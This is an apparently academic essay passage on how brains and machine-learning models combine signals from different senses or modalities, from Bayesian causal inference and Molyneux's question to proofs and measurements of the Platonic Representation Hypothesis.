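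The calculation also relies on conditional independence, which means that once the common cause is given, the signal in one channel provides no further information about the signal in the other. Here, an error in the seen position must not help predict the error in the heard position. This is plausible for eyes and ears, which are separate organs, but harder to assume for captions and photographs. Anything that disturbed both channels at once would weaken the evidence, as a power surge would for Squint.

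### Where people hear a sound

Körding and colleagues tested their model on 19 students. In each trial, the students saw a visual pattern, heard a burst of noise, or both, for 35 milliseconds. The pattern and the noise each came from one of five positions between 10° left and 10° right, and the students pressed buttons to report where they had seen the pattern and heard the noise. With four adjustable numbers, the model accounted for 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies. A model that always fused the two signals accounted for only 56%, and a model that never combined them could not account for how far the pattern shifted the apparent position of the noise.

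The fitted value of p averaged 0.28, so the students did not assume that the signals belonged together. With that value in the example above, the probability of one cause never rises above 39%, even when the light and the sound match perfectly. This helps to explain why the sound moved only part of the way towards the light.

The researchers also applied the model to an earlier experiment, in which people pointed to where a sound came from and said whether it had the same cause as a light. The model explained 72% of the variance in the judgements about causes and 87% of the variance in how far the light shifted where people heard the sound. It also reproduced people's tendency to place the sound too far from the light when they judged that there were two causes. Suppose the sound is straight ahead and the light is 5° to the right. When random error makes the sound seem further right, people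 judge that there is one cause, so the trials on which they report two causes are mostly those where error made the sound seem further left. Sorting the trials by people's answers is therefore enough to create the effect, even if the light doesn't repel the sound.

Shams and Beierholm, in *Bayesian Causal Inference*, review many later studies in which the same kind of model fits people's judgements of position, timing and weight, as well as some results from monkeys. A good fit does not prove that brains carry out these calculations, because different processes can produce the same behaviour, as Wiese notes. Brain scans provide some further support. Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, scanned people while they located lights and sounds. Early visual and auditory areas represented the positions as if the signals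 had separate causes. A higher area, in the parietal cortex, represented the positions as if the signals had one cause, and a neighbouring area took both possibilities into account. So the signals converge inside one system, as Dretske and Lloyd required.

### False common causes

A ventriloquist moves a puppet's mouth in time with their own speech, and the audience hears the voice coming from the puppet. Körding and colleagues describe this as an inference to a single cause, the talking puppet. The audience is right that the sight and the sound have a common cause, but that cause is the ventriloquist.

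Other illusions work similarly. Shams and Beierholm describe one in which people see one flash, hear two beeps and report two flashes. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter hides a person's real hand, puts a rubber hand in its place, and strokes both at the same time. Many people then feel the rubber hand is their own. A model with two competing explanations (one hand producing all the signals, or a real hand producing the touch and a rubber hand producing the sight) accounts for the illusion. It also predicted that some people would have the illusion without any stroking, which experiments confirmed, and that it would disappear if the hands were 30 cm or more apart, which matches earlier findings.

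In these cases, agreement between the senses is good evidence that something links the signals, but poor evidence of what that link is. It may be an experimenter using two brushes or a computer that triggers a flash and a beep together. Texts and pictures of dragons raise the same difficulty, since they match even though dragons don't exist.

To conclude from the illusions that perceptual states are about distal things, we have to assume that the audience is mistaken. They are mistaken only if their state is about where the voice comes from, since a state about whether the two signals match in timing would be correct. But whether a state can be mistaken in that way is part of what a theory of content has to explain.

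### Learning which signals go together

A brain needs to know how two signals correspond before it can combine them. For example, it receives information about a cup's size through light on the retina when the cup is seen, and through the position of the fingers when it is felt. Ernst (2007), in *Learning to integrate arbitrary signals from vision and touch*, suggests that a developing brain could learn the correspondence because the two signals vary together, and might form its concept of an object's size this way.

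Ernst tested whether people can learn a new correspondence, using brightness and stiffness because they have no obvious connection in everyday life. Twelve people looked at virtual squares in a mirror while a robot arm attached to one finger simulated the squares' stiffness. In each trial they had to pick the odd one out of three squares, two of which were identical. During 500 training trials, brighter squares were always stiffer for some people and always softer for others.

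Ernst predicted that training would make some differences harder to notice. Suppose someone has learned that bright squares are stiff. When they encounter a bright, soft square, their brain should adjust both signals towards values that fit the rule. It should do the same with a dark, stiff square, so the two squares would seem more alike than they are. Differences that follow the rule, such as the difference between a bright, stiff square and a dark, soft one, should remain as easy to notice as before.

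Before training, nine of the twelve people were about equally good at noticing the two kinds of difference. Afterwards, they were relatively worse at noticing differences that broke the rule (p < 0.005), and eight of the nine changed in the predicted direction. The other three had not been equally good at both before training, but their results also shifted in the predicted direction. Nobody who was unaware of the study's purpose reported noticing the rule.

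This is a small study, but it suggests that about an hour of training is enough for a brain to start merging signals connected only by a rule in an experimenter's computer program. It also complicates the use of agreement as evidence, because once a brain expects two signals to match, it alters them so that they match better, and their agreement is then partly the brain's own doing. Ernst also notes that what people learn this way can reflect only the statistics of the signals after the senses have converted them, and not directly those of the physical objects. The same limit applied to Dretske's rat when it learned the smell of snakes.

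### Molyneux's question

In 1688 William Molyneux, a Dublin lawyer, asked the philosopher John Locke about a person born blind who can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If that person gained sight, could they tell which was which just by looking?

Clarke (2016), in *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, explains why the answer matters. The person has had no chance to learn how felt shapes look, so if they recognised the shapes at once, without reasoning their way to the answer, sight and touch would already have to share some spatial structure.

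Held and colleagues tested a version of the question in 2011 with people who had gained sight through treatment. The five patients were aged 8 to 17 and had previously had little or no sight, according to *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration*. They could tell objects apart by sight but could not match what they saw to what they had felt. The ability to match them developed gradually after treatment. *Molyneux's answer* (2024) argues that this fits predictive processing, because a brain with no visual experience has no basis for predicting what a felt object will look like.

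The philosopher John Schwenkler objected that the patients may not have seen the shapes well enough for a fair test. According to *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* (Cheng, 2015), he argued that the patients could have matched one seen object to another by simple features, such as the number of lines, without seeing the whole shape. Their failure to match sight with touch might then reflect poor vision rather than a lack of common structure.

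Studies of newborn babies avoid the problem of newly restored sight, but newborns' vision is still immature. *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?* describes a method in which a baby holds an object until it becomes familiar, and researchers then show the baby that object and a new one. If babies treat the familiar object differently by sight alone, touch and sight must have some connection before babies can learn it from seeing and feeling things together.

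Molyneux's choice of two shapes also shows a limit of comparing layouts. If sight and touch each recorded only how different the cube and sphere were, a person could not tell which shape they saw matched which shape they had felt, because the difference is the same in either direction. They would need more objects to compare, or a feature that both senses can detect, such as corners.

### What the mathematics leaves open

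Even if predictive processing is right about how brains work, its equations may not settle what brain states are about. Wiese uses a distinction from the philosopher Frances Egan to address this. A cash register adds numbers, so its states stand for numbers, which are their mathematical content. We also say that one state stands for the price of an apple and another for the price of a pear. Egan calls this cognitive content, and it corresponds to content in the ordinary sense. The same number could also be the price of something else.

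In predictive processing, the mathematical contents are quantities such as estimates, predictions and errors. Wiese argues that these limit which ordinary contents we can assign, just as we cannot sensibly say that a cash register doubles the first price if it is adding two prices. But the general mathematics sets only weak limits, because much the same equations appear in Rick Grush's theory that the brain simulates the body's movements and in the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something through noisy measurements. Wiese thinks that more specific limits come from predictive processing's detailed models, its claims about attention and action, and the way its layers influence one another, but most of the models are still too general for anyone to derive ordinary contents from them.

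Shams and Beierholm count the causal inference model's wide use as a strength, because similar calculations fit judgements about whether a sound and a light share a source, and whether an oval image comes from an oval object or a tilted circle. For a theory of content, this flexibility is a drawback, because the arithmetic would be the same if v and a stood for something other than positions. We know that they stand for positions because we know how the experiment works.

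Anderson (2017), in *Of Bayes and Bullets*, gives the blunter example of armies using Bayes' theorem to aim artillery, adjusting a gun's settings according to where its shells land. A targeting computer can do this without believing anything. Anderson also points out that if a brain represents whatever it predicts, the most natural conclusion is that each layer represents the layer below it, which is the distality problem again. A higher layer that receives signals from both eyes and ears could be about the dog, but it could equally be about activity in the layers that feed into it.

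### Whether the brain is shut off from the world

Hohwy argues that predictive processing leaves the mind secluded behind its sensory input. Suppose you see a footprint in the snow and conclude that a burglar has been there. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is your evidence for the burglar. This is reasonable until somebody suggests that hoaxers made the footprint. You then need independent evidence, because the footprint was your only reason for believing in a burglar.

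Another sense can often provide independent evidence. If you think you may be imagining a dog, you can reach out and touch it. But touch is also sensory input, and Hohwy argues that no independent evidence exists against which to check all of a brain's input at once. A scientist who controlled every nerve could make sight, sound and touch agree perfectly. Hohwy accepts that predictive processing therefore implies a form of scepticism, but he does not accept that the mind is completely sealed off, because prediction errors constantly correct it.

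Clark accepts that perception involves inference but denies that this puts a worrying barrier between mind and world. Clark sees the brain as an "action-oriented engagement machine" that uses inference to make contact with its surroundings. Hohwy replies that faster processing and more layers do not make a brain less secluded from the world, and that a simple system that barely tracks one feature of its environment is secluded in exactly the same sense as a human brain.

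Anderson rejects the assumption, shared by Hohwy and at times by Clark, that we have access only to what happens at our nerves. If the reason is that nerves are closer in the causal chain than the things we perceive, such as dogs, then the chemicals at the nearest synapse are closer still, and we would have access only to those. Anderson also objects to Hohwy's picture of someone shut in a dark house, trying to work out what is tapping outside. People move around, and what they see, hear and feel changes in regular ways as they do. Drawing on the psychologist James Gibson, Anderson argues that these changes contain enough information to reveal the shape of the world, so perception, whose function is to guide action, does not have to reconstruct it from poor evidence.

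Hohwy answers the point about movement by saying that acting only gives the brain more sensory input to explain. Anderson offers no argument against scepticism. He assumes that any theory leading to it is wrong somewhere, which will not persuade someone willing to accept scepticism.

But seclusion would not show that perceptual states are about sensory input. When hoaxers fool someone into believing there was a burglar, the belief is false because it is about a burglar, whereas a belief about a footprint-shaped mark would be true. Likewise, the scientist who controls every nerve can deceive a brain about dogs only if some of its states are about dogs. Hohwy's sceptical argument concerns whether a brain can know that its states are correct, and it rests on the assumption that they are about the outside world.

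Anderson suggests a partial explanation, that mental states are directed at things because the actions they guide are directed at those things. A frog's visual state would then be about prey because it guides the frog in catching prey, even without a second sense to confirm it.

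## The mathematical case for convergence

Unlike a person's sight and hearing, a language model and a vision model trained separately never exchange signals, so if their states match, the cause must lie outside both. Huh and colleagues think the cause is the world that text and pictures describe. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as text or images) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Training data are like the shadows, and the models supposedly recover what casts them.

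Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence:

- **More tasks.** Fewer internal representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, so models that can do more have fewer ways to differ.
- **More capacity.** If some representation is the best one for a training objective, large models are more likely to find it. Two small models may settle on different approximations to it.
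- **A bias towards simple solutions.** A large network could fit its data in countless convoluted ways, but networks tend to find simple fits, and the hypothesis is that this tendency grows with size.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also mentions that models may converge because researchers prefer to build systems that resemble people and run well on the available hardware.

These pressures might explain why two vision models come to resemble each other, but not why a language model should resemble a vision model, because the best representation for predicting text might be quite unlike the best one for pictures. Ramidi and Scharp similarly object that the pressures concern why shared structure would grow, not why there is any. Huh and colleagues' answer is a proof about an idealised world.

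### From co-occurrence to similarity

The proof goes as follows:

1. The world is a sequence of separate events, Z. Each event produces a picture, X, and a caption, Y.
2. Both kinds of observation are one-to-one. The same event always produces the same picture, and different events never produce the same picture. The same goes for captions.
3. A learner receives pairs of pictures. Some pairs come from nearby moments and others from moments chosen at random, and the learner must estimate which kind each pair is. This is a form of contrastive learning.
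4. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a pair from nearby moments consists of a and b, and let q be the share of all pairs that come from nearby moments. The correct odds that a given pair comes from nearby moments are then q × P(a, b) / ((1 − q) × P(a) × P(b)).
5. The logarithm of these odds is PMI(a, b) plus a constant, where PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]. This is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance.
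6. Suppose the learner calculates its answer by multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the results, a common measure of similarity. A perfectly trained learner's similarities then equal the PMI plus a constant.
7. One-to-one observation leaves probabilities unchanged. Two pictures therefore have the same PMI as the two events behind them, and so do the two captions. A learner trained on pictures and a learner trained on captions end up with the same table of similarities, give or take a constant.

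The proof also requires the events to be linked smoothly enough for suitable embeddings to exist. It covers contrastive learners, but most language models learn by predicting tokens. Huh and colleagues cite other work suggesting that predictive learners also pick up co-occurrence, and they present the PMI table as only one candidate for what models are converging on.

### Four events in a park

Suppose that only four things happen in a park: a dog runs past, a ball lands, a fox appears or a hen wanders by. Each makes up a quarter of all events. When one of two nearby events is a dog, the other is also a dog half the time, a ball a quarter of the time, and a fox or a hen an eighth of the time each. The same proportions hold for balls, with dog and ball swapped, and foxes and hens are related to each other in the same way as dogs and balls.

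A ball is as common near a dog as it is in general, so the PMI of dog and ball is log₂(0.25/0.25) = 0. For dog and dog it is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1, and for dog and hen it is log₂(0.125/0.25) = −1. The full table is:

| | Dog | Ball | Fox | Hen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Ball | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fox | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hen | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If two-thirds of the learner's pairs come from nearby moments, the constant is log₂(2) = 1, so the similarities should be 2, 1 and 0. These embeddings achieve that exactly:

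- dog: (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- ball: (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- fox: (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0)
- hen: (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1)

As long as each event has its own caption, a learner trained on captions faces the same probabilities and arrives at the same table.

Now suppose the caption writers call the fox a dog, so half of all captions read "dog". Near a ball, the other event is a dog a quarter of the time and a fox an eighth of the time, so its caption reads "dog" three-eighths of the time. The PMI of "dog" and "ball" is therefore log₂(0.375/0.5), or about −0.42.

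| Pair of events | PMI from pictures | PMI from merged captions |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and ball | 0 | −0.42 |
| Dog and hen | −1 | −0.42 |
| Fox and ball | −1 | −0.42 |
| Fox and hen | 0 | −0.42 |
| Dog and fox | −1 | 0.32 |
| Ball and hen | −1 | −1 |

No constant can make the two columns match, because the dog is closer to the ball than to the hen in the pictures but equally close to both in the captions. The caption learner's table describes exactly how the captions co-occur, but the captions no longer co-occur in the way the events do.

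A model that reads longer passages could recover some of the difference. A "dog" caption next to a "hen" caption refers to a fox two times out of three, so the surrounding words partly indicate which animal it was.

### What Z could be

The proof first shows that the learner's table matches the statistics of its observations. To show that the table also matches the statistics of events, it assumes that observations are one-to-one with events. Someone who thinks that a vision model's states are about pixel grids, and a language model's about strings of tokens, can therefore accept every step. In the idealised world, the two tables would match whether the states were about events or about inputs, so the match is not evidence for one view over the other.

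Huh and colleagues allow for this in their definition of Z. An event can be the state of the world at some moment, but it can also be any variable that indexes observations, "with no further physical meaning". Under the second interpretation, Z could be the file number that links a photograph to its caption. Huh and colleagues add that this interpretation may be closer to Plato, because some scholars think his allegory of the cave rejects the idea of a true world state.

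Ramidi and Scharp find the idea of a world model unclear here. The distribution of events, P(Z), produces the events and so isn't a model of them. Knowledge of P(Z) would be a model, but it is unclear in what sense a network knows P(Z), so they conclude that the "knowledge" must be the PMI table itself. They also object that the framework cannot model the many texts and images that are not observations of anything, such as pictures of dragons. The framework can model them if Z is merely an index, since a file number can link a picture to its caption whether the picture shows a dragon or a dog. But then convergence on the statistics of Z would not be convergence on reality.

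### Captions that leave things out

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. They note that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech. A simpler example they give is that the word "apple" doesn't specify whether the apple is red or green. They suggest that when one signal carries less information than the other, the two representations will align only up to a cap set by the information the signals share and the capacity of each model. In the park example, a picture carries 2 bits of information about which event occurred, and a merged caption carries 1.5.

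They left open whether the cap matters in practice, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that it does. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats a caption's embedding as the sum of a part due to the scene and a deviation due to that particular caption. Averaging over several captions of one scene reduces the deviation, but it would not help in the park example, where every caption makes the same substitution.

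### Recovering what pictures and captions share

Two models can agree without having found the hidden causes of their data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes training that always leads to the same representation (statistical identifiability) from training that leads to a representation matching part of the process that generated the data (structural identifiability). Several theorems now establish structural identifiability without assuming that every event has exactly one picture and one caption.

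Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, divide the hidden factors behind a picture and its caption into four groups. Content, c, is the same for both. Style, s, may change between them. The factors m₁ affect only the picture, and m₂ only the caption. So

picture = f₁(c, s, m₁) and caption = f₂(c, s̃, m₂),

where s̃ is an altered version of s. One encoder reads pictures and another reads captions. Training pulls the embedding of each picture towards that of its own caption, while keeping the embeddings as a whole spread out. The theorem states that the best possible encoders output h(c), where h is some invertible function. In other words, the embeddings contain all the content and nothing else, although h may mix and distort the individual factors.

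The theorem assumes that:

- the training data are matched pairs of pictures and captions with exactly the same content;
- every style factor has some chance of changing between picture and caption;
- the picture-only and caption-only factors are independent of each other and of everything else;
- f₁ and f₂ are smooth and invertible, so a picture determines all of its own factors and a caption all of its own;
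- all the factors vary continuously, and any combination of values is possible;
- the embedding has as many entries as there are content factors;
- training reaches the best solution with unlimited data.

In simulations, Daunhawer and colleagues could predict content from the embeddings almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.95) but could not predict the picture-only or caption-only factors at all. They then used computer-rendered scenes with generated captions. The embeddings captured the object's shape and position, but they also contained information about phrasing, a caption-only factor that they should have discarded. A classifier could identify which of five phrase types a caption used with 48–80% accuracy. The researchers attribute this to phrasing being a discrete rather than continuous factor, which is a concern because ordinary captions consist entirely of discrete words.

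Unlike the one-to-one proof, this theorem gives a reason why a vision model's state would depend on the dog and not on noise from the camera. It also brings the channels together during training, which is closer to what Dretske and Lloyd had in mind. But it applies to models trained on matched pictures and captions, such as CLIP, and not to a text-only model and a vision model trained separately. And since f₁ is invertible, the content is a function of the pixels, so one could still say the state is about a complicated feature of the pixel grid.

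A further difficulty arises if the caption writer saw only the photograph. Everything the photograph and caption share about the dog then comes through the photograph, so the state could be about what the photograph shows and not about the dog itself. Huh and colleagues allow for this possibility too, since their diagram of the hypothesis includes an arrow from picture to text.

Real captions also omit and alter content. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a picture of a large black cat with a caption describing a red cat, which preserves only the animal's shape. They prove that the best encoders depend only on the shared factors that captions neither omit nor alter, and more data of the same kind would not change this. Their assumptions are similar to those of Daunhawer and colleagues, except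 that a picture must contain all the meaningful factors and any alterations must occur at random.

Their guarantee is also weaker in that it only ensures that the encoders can distinguish a state from others very close to it. Two states that are far apart may still have the same embedding. However, an omitted factor may remain partly predictable if it is correlated with factors that the captions include, as the fox is with the hen.

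Other researchers have extended these results. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) covers any number of modalities. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) recovers what each subset of modalities shares, assuming that factors specific to one modality never cause factors specific to another.

### Encoders trained apart

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, an image encoder and a text encoder that never see matched pictures and captions learn the same embedding up to a rotation, which leaves all similarities unchanged. Each encoder is a JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns to give similar embeddings to two related inputs without giving every input the same embedding. One might train on pairs of photographs and the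 other on pairs of captions. The three main assumptions are that every observation determines the state of the world behind it, that the pairs link the same states equally often in both modalities, and that the best embedding is unique up to a rotation.

The proof uses the fact that, if every observation determines its state, the two training problems are the same except for their symbols. The earlier proof uses much the same step, and both leave it unclear whether the states are about the world or the inputs.

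Balestriero and LeCun also consider versions in which one state has many observations, such as photographs from different angles. Two crops of one photograph share a viewpoint and lighting, so an encoder trained on crops may use part of its embedding to represent these, and no caption model could match that part. These versions still require each observation to determine its state, and they accept that captions do not. When the pairs link states differently in the two modalities, Balestriero and LeCun can prove only a limit on how far apart the embeddings will be.

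The park example shows why uniqueness matters. With one number per embedding, the best encoder gives the dog and the ball one value and the fox and the hen the opposite value. With two numbers, different encoders tie for best. One uses its second number to separate the dog from the ball and gives the fox and the hen identical embeddings. Another separates the fox from the hen and gives the dog and the ball identical embeddings, and no rotation turns one of these encoders into the other.

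*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) examines the case in which both inputs in a pair always show the same state. Training then provides no information about which different states are alike. With 60 states and eight numbers per embedding, two perfectly trained encoders could be entirely unrelated. Two views of one scene are therefore not enough by themselves to guarantee convergence. This doesn't refute the theorem, which allows pairs that link different states and assumes uniqueness. The choice of pairs also matters more generally. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of self-supervised learning, suggests that different ways of creating pairs could have different "Platonic ideals".

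### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob each explain two observations, X₁ and X₂, using a hidden variable, or latent. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each one's latent explains everything that connects the two observations. The second assumption, which Wentworth and Lorell call mediation, means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent.

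Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either observation alone determines it. The temperature of a gas is an example. Measuring any moderately large part of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one part provides almost no information about a distant part.

If Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of Bob's, because each observation alone reveals her latent and Bob's latent accounts for everything the observations share. Conversely, if Alice wants this guarantee whatever latent Bob uses, hers must be natural, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent.

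The results still hold with small errors. For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Either batch usually reveals whether the coin favours heads, so this fact is approximately redundant. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first batch.

In the park example, where X₁ is a photograph and X₂ is a merged caption, the natural latent has three values: "dog or fox", "ball" and "hen". The photograph and the caption each determine its value, and once that value is known, the caption provides no further information about the photograph. The actual event, which has four possible values, is not a natural latent because the caption is the same for a dog and a fox. Natural latents therefore don't solve the disjunction problem here, since the natural latent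 has the disjunctive content we wanted to rule out.

They don't solve the distality problem either. Bob's latent could be the photograph itself, and Alice could still translate it into her own. So translation can succeed even if one agent's latent is about animals and the other's is about pixels.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover a text-only model and a vision-only model, because they don't predict the same observations. Wentworth and Lorell do expect, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that many systems will converge on natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that explain the connection between observations and the largest that every observation reveals.

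### Relations without an ideal object

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what models are converging to. *Reality and Practice* (2026), which draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, accepts both the evidence of convergence and the mathematics, but argues that the mathematics supports only claims about relations. The mathematics compares representations by their tables of similarities, and the table they converge on is a co-occurrence statistic. The idea of an ideal reality behind that table goes beyond what the mathematics supports. On this reading, language and vision match because people use words and images together in practices that the physical world constrains. Those practices change, so the shared structure reflects them only at a particular time.

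*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues that identifiability theorems let us recover a family of descriptions rather than a unique hidden state of the world. These descriptions count as equivalent because they preserve the same relations.

The relational reading of the proofs seems right. The park example has the same ambiguity as Molyneux's cube and sphere, because swapping the dog with the fox and the ball with the hen leaves every number in the first PMI table unchanged. Balestriero and LeCun note that researchers can sometimes match two models' embeddings from their structure alone. But this connects the models' states to each other, not to things in the world such as dogs.

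The states may still carry information about dogs, and they may still be about dogs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* suggests looking beyond the table, and it treats part of a representation as meaningful to the extent that it corresponds to predictable changes in what we observe when someone manipulates the world.

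## Similarity scores between text-only and vision models

The proofs concern ideal learners, so researchers have to measure how closely real models agree. They often do this by comparing neighbours. If a photograph of a dog lies close to a photograph of a fox in the vision model, they check whether the dog's caption also lies close to the fox's caption in the language model.

### Counting shared neighbours

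Take n pictures, each with its own caption. The vision model encodes the pictures and the language model encodes the captions. For each item, list its k closest neighbours in each model, count the items that appear on both lists, and divide by k. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of these fractions:

score = (1/n) × Σ |V(i) ∩ L(i)| / k

Here V(i) is item i's list of neighbours in the vision model, and L(i) is its list in the language model.

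Suppose there are five items and k is 2. The vision model groups the animals together, while the language model has learned from many stories in which dogs chase balls and foxes chase hens.

| Item | Closest two in the vision model | Closest two in the language model | Fraction shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | fox, hen | ball, fox | 0.5 |
| Fox | dog, hen | hen, dog | 1 |
| Hen | dog, fox | fox, dog | 1 |
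| Ball | truck, hen | dog, truck | 0.5 |
| Truck | ball, hen | ball, dog | 0.5 |

The score is 0.7, but two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average because each list contains two of only four possible neighbours. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours in each list and n is the number of items. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, it is just under 0.01.

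The score ignores distances. The fox could be twice as close to the dog in one model as in the other, and the score would not change as long as the lists stayed the same. Someone must also pair the pictures with their captions before the score can be computed, although some experiments work without pairs.

### The 2024 measurements

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, with k set to 10. A network processes its input in a series of layers, each with its own embedding, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. They also measured how well each language model predicted ordinary web text.

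The better a language model predicted text, the higher its similarity scores with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also scored higher with the language models. CLIP, which is trained on matched pictures and captions, scored higher than vision models trained without text, but its score fell after further training to sort pictures into categories.

The scores reached only about 0.16, meaning that an item's two lists of ten shared an average of 1.6 neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences still to explain. In a smaller test with different pictures, they found that more detailed captions raised the scores.

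A score of 0.16 is hard to interpret without knowing what score chance and the method of comparison could produce, and what score two good models of the same kind of data reach. Researchers call the second score the same-modality ceiling. Studies from 2026 estimate both.

### How width and depth inflate scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score as more similar simply because they are larger. One cause is width, the number of entries in an embedding. Width mainly affects measures that compare the whole layout of the embeddings, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares the two models' complete tables of similarities and equals 1 when the tables match up to a scaling factor.

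If two sets of embeddings are unrelated, their entries will still correlate a little by accident, and wider embeddings offer more opportunities for this. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for unrelated random embeddings with d₁ and d₂ entries, the squared correlations add up on average to

d₁ × d₂ / (n − 1).

Even after CKA's rescaling, its chance level grows roughly with d/n, the embedding width divided by the number of items. In the 2024 comparison, d/n was as high as 8. CKA can also overstate the similarity of models that do share something, because with n fixed it approaches 1 as the embeddings get wider, even if the true similarity is much lower. The mutual nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this problem, because its chance level is k/(n − 1) whatever the width.

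The other cause is depth, which affects both kinds of measure. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers, and two models with 48 layers each have 2,304. If researchers report only the best pair, the deeper models have four times as many chances of getting a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together:

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer.
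2. Repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers.
3. Do this 200 times, and find the threshold t that only about 5% of the results exceed.
4. Replace the real score s with (s − t)/(1 − t), or with 0 if s is below t.

For example, a neighbour score of 0.15 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.13. A CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, so most of the apparent similarity came from the method.

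Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They say that the global trend largely disappears, although a correlation of 0.45 suggests that some of it may remain. A version of CKA that is sensitive to exact distances between close neighbours showed no alignment after correction.

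They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall layout. This is weaker than Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, which implies it, because two layouts that matched completely would also have matching neighbours. Videos gave a similar result, though the neighbour score rose with language-model ability only for the larger video models.

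### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

Neighbour lists and CKA differ in two ways at once, because neighbour lists are local and ignore distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances. It uses each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

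After the shuffling correction, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would predict, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You et al. conclude that convergence is not only local. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so about half or more of its links are as local as possible. This may partly explain why the tree scores and the neighbour scores had a correlation of 0.968.

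Their results on distance are clearer. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ),

where a and b are the link's lengths in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, for 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and for almost nothing when τ is 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the tree score fell slightly faster.

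Any two non-identical models would lose points on such a test, so the fall in scores alone means little. But the advantage of larger models over smaller ones also shrank as the test became stricter, which is more informative. Larger models agree more about which items belong together, but there is much less evidence that they agree more about how far apart the items are.

### Larger comparison sets

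In a set of 1,024 varied pictures, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car might have a photograph of a lorry as its nearest neighbour because the set contains no other car. The text model compares captions of the same pictures, so the two models can agree simply because the set contains no closer match.

*Back into Plato's Cave* kept the same 1,024 items but looked for their neighbours in much larger sets, with up to 15 million pictures and captions. It mainly compared the vision model DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

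| Neighbours counted | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The test gets harder as the set grows, so scores were likely to fall somewhat. But they were far more stable for pairs of models with the same kind of input. With one neighbour counted, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes scored between 0.59 and 0.62 throughout, and two DINOv2 models scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Each of these pairs comes from one family, which makes high agreement easier to reach. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which come from different families, agreed less than the two DINOv2 models, but their scores were still much more stable than those of the text-vision pair.

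With more items to choose from, each model finds better neighbours, but often different ones. For a captioned photograph of a car, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be another car photographed from the same angle, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same model of car.

The scores in the large sets are still thousands of times higher than chance, because two models picking ten neighbours at random out of 15 million would almost never pick the same ones. When the researchers looked at the remaining matches, most were near-duplicates that they had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently, so the scores are weak evidence that the models share fine detail.

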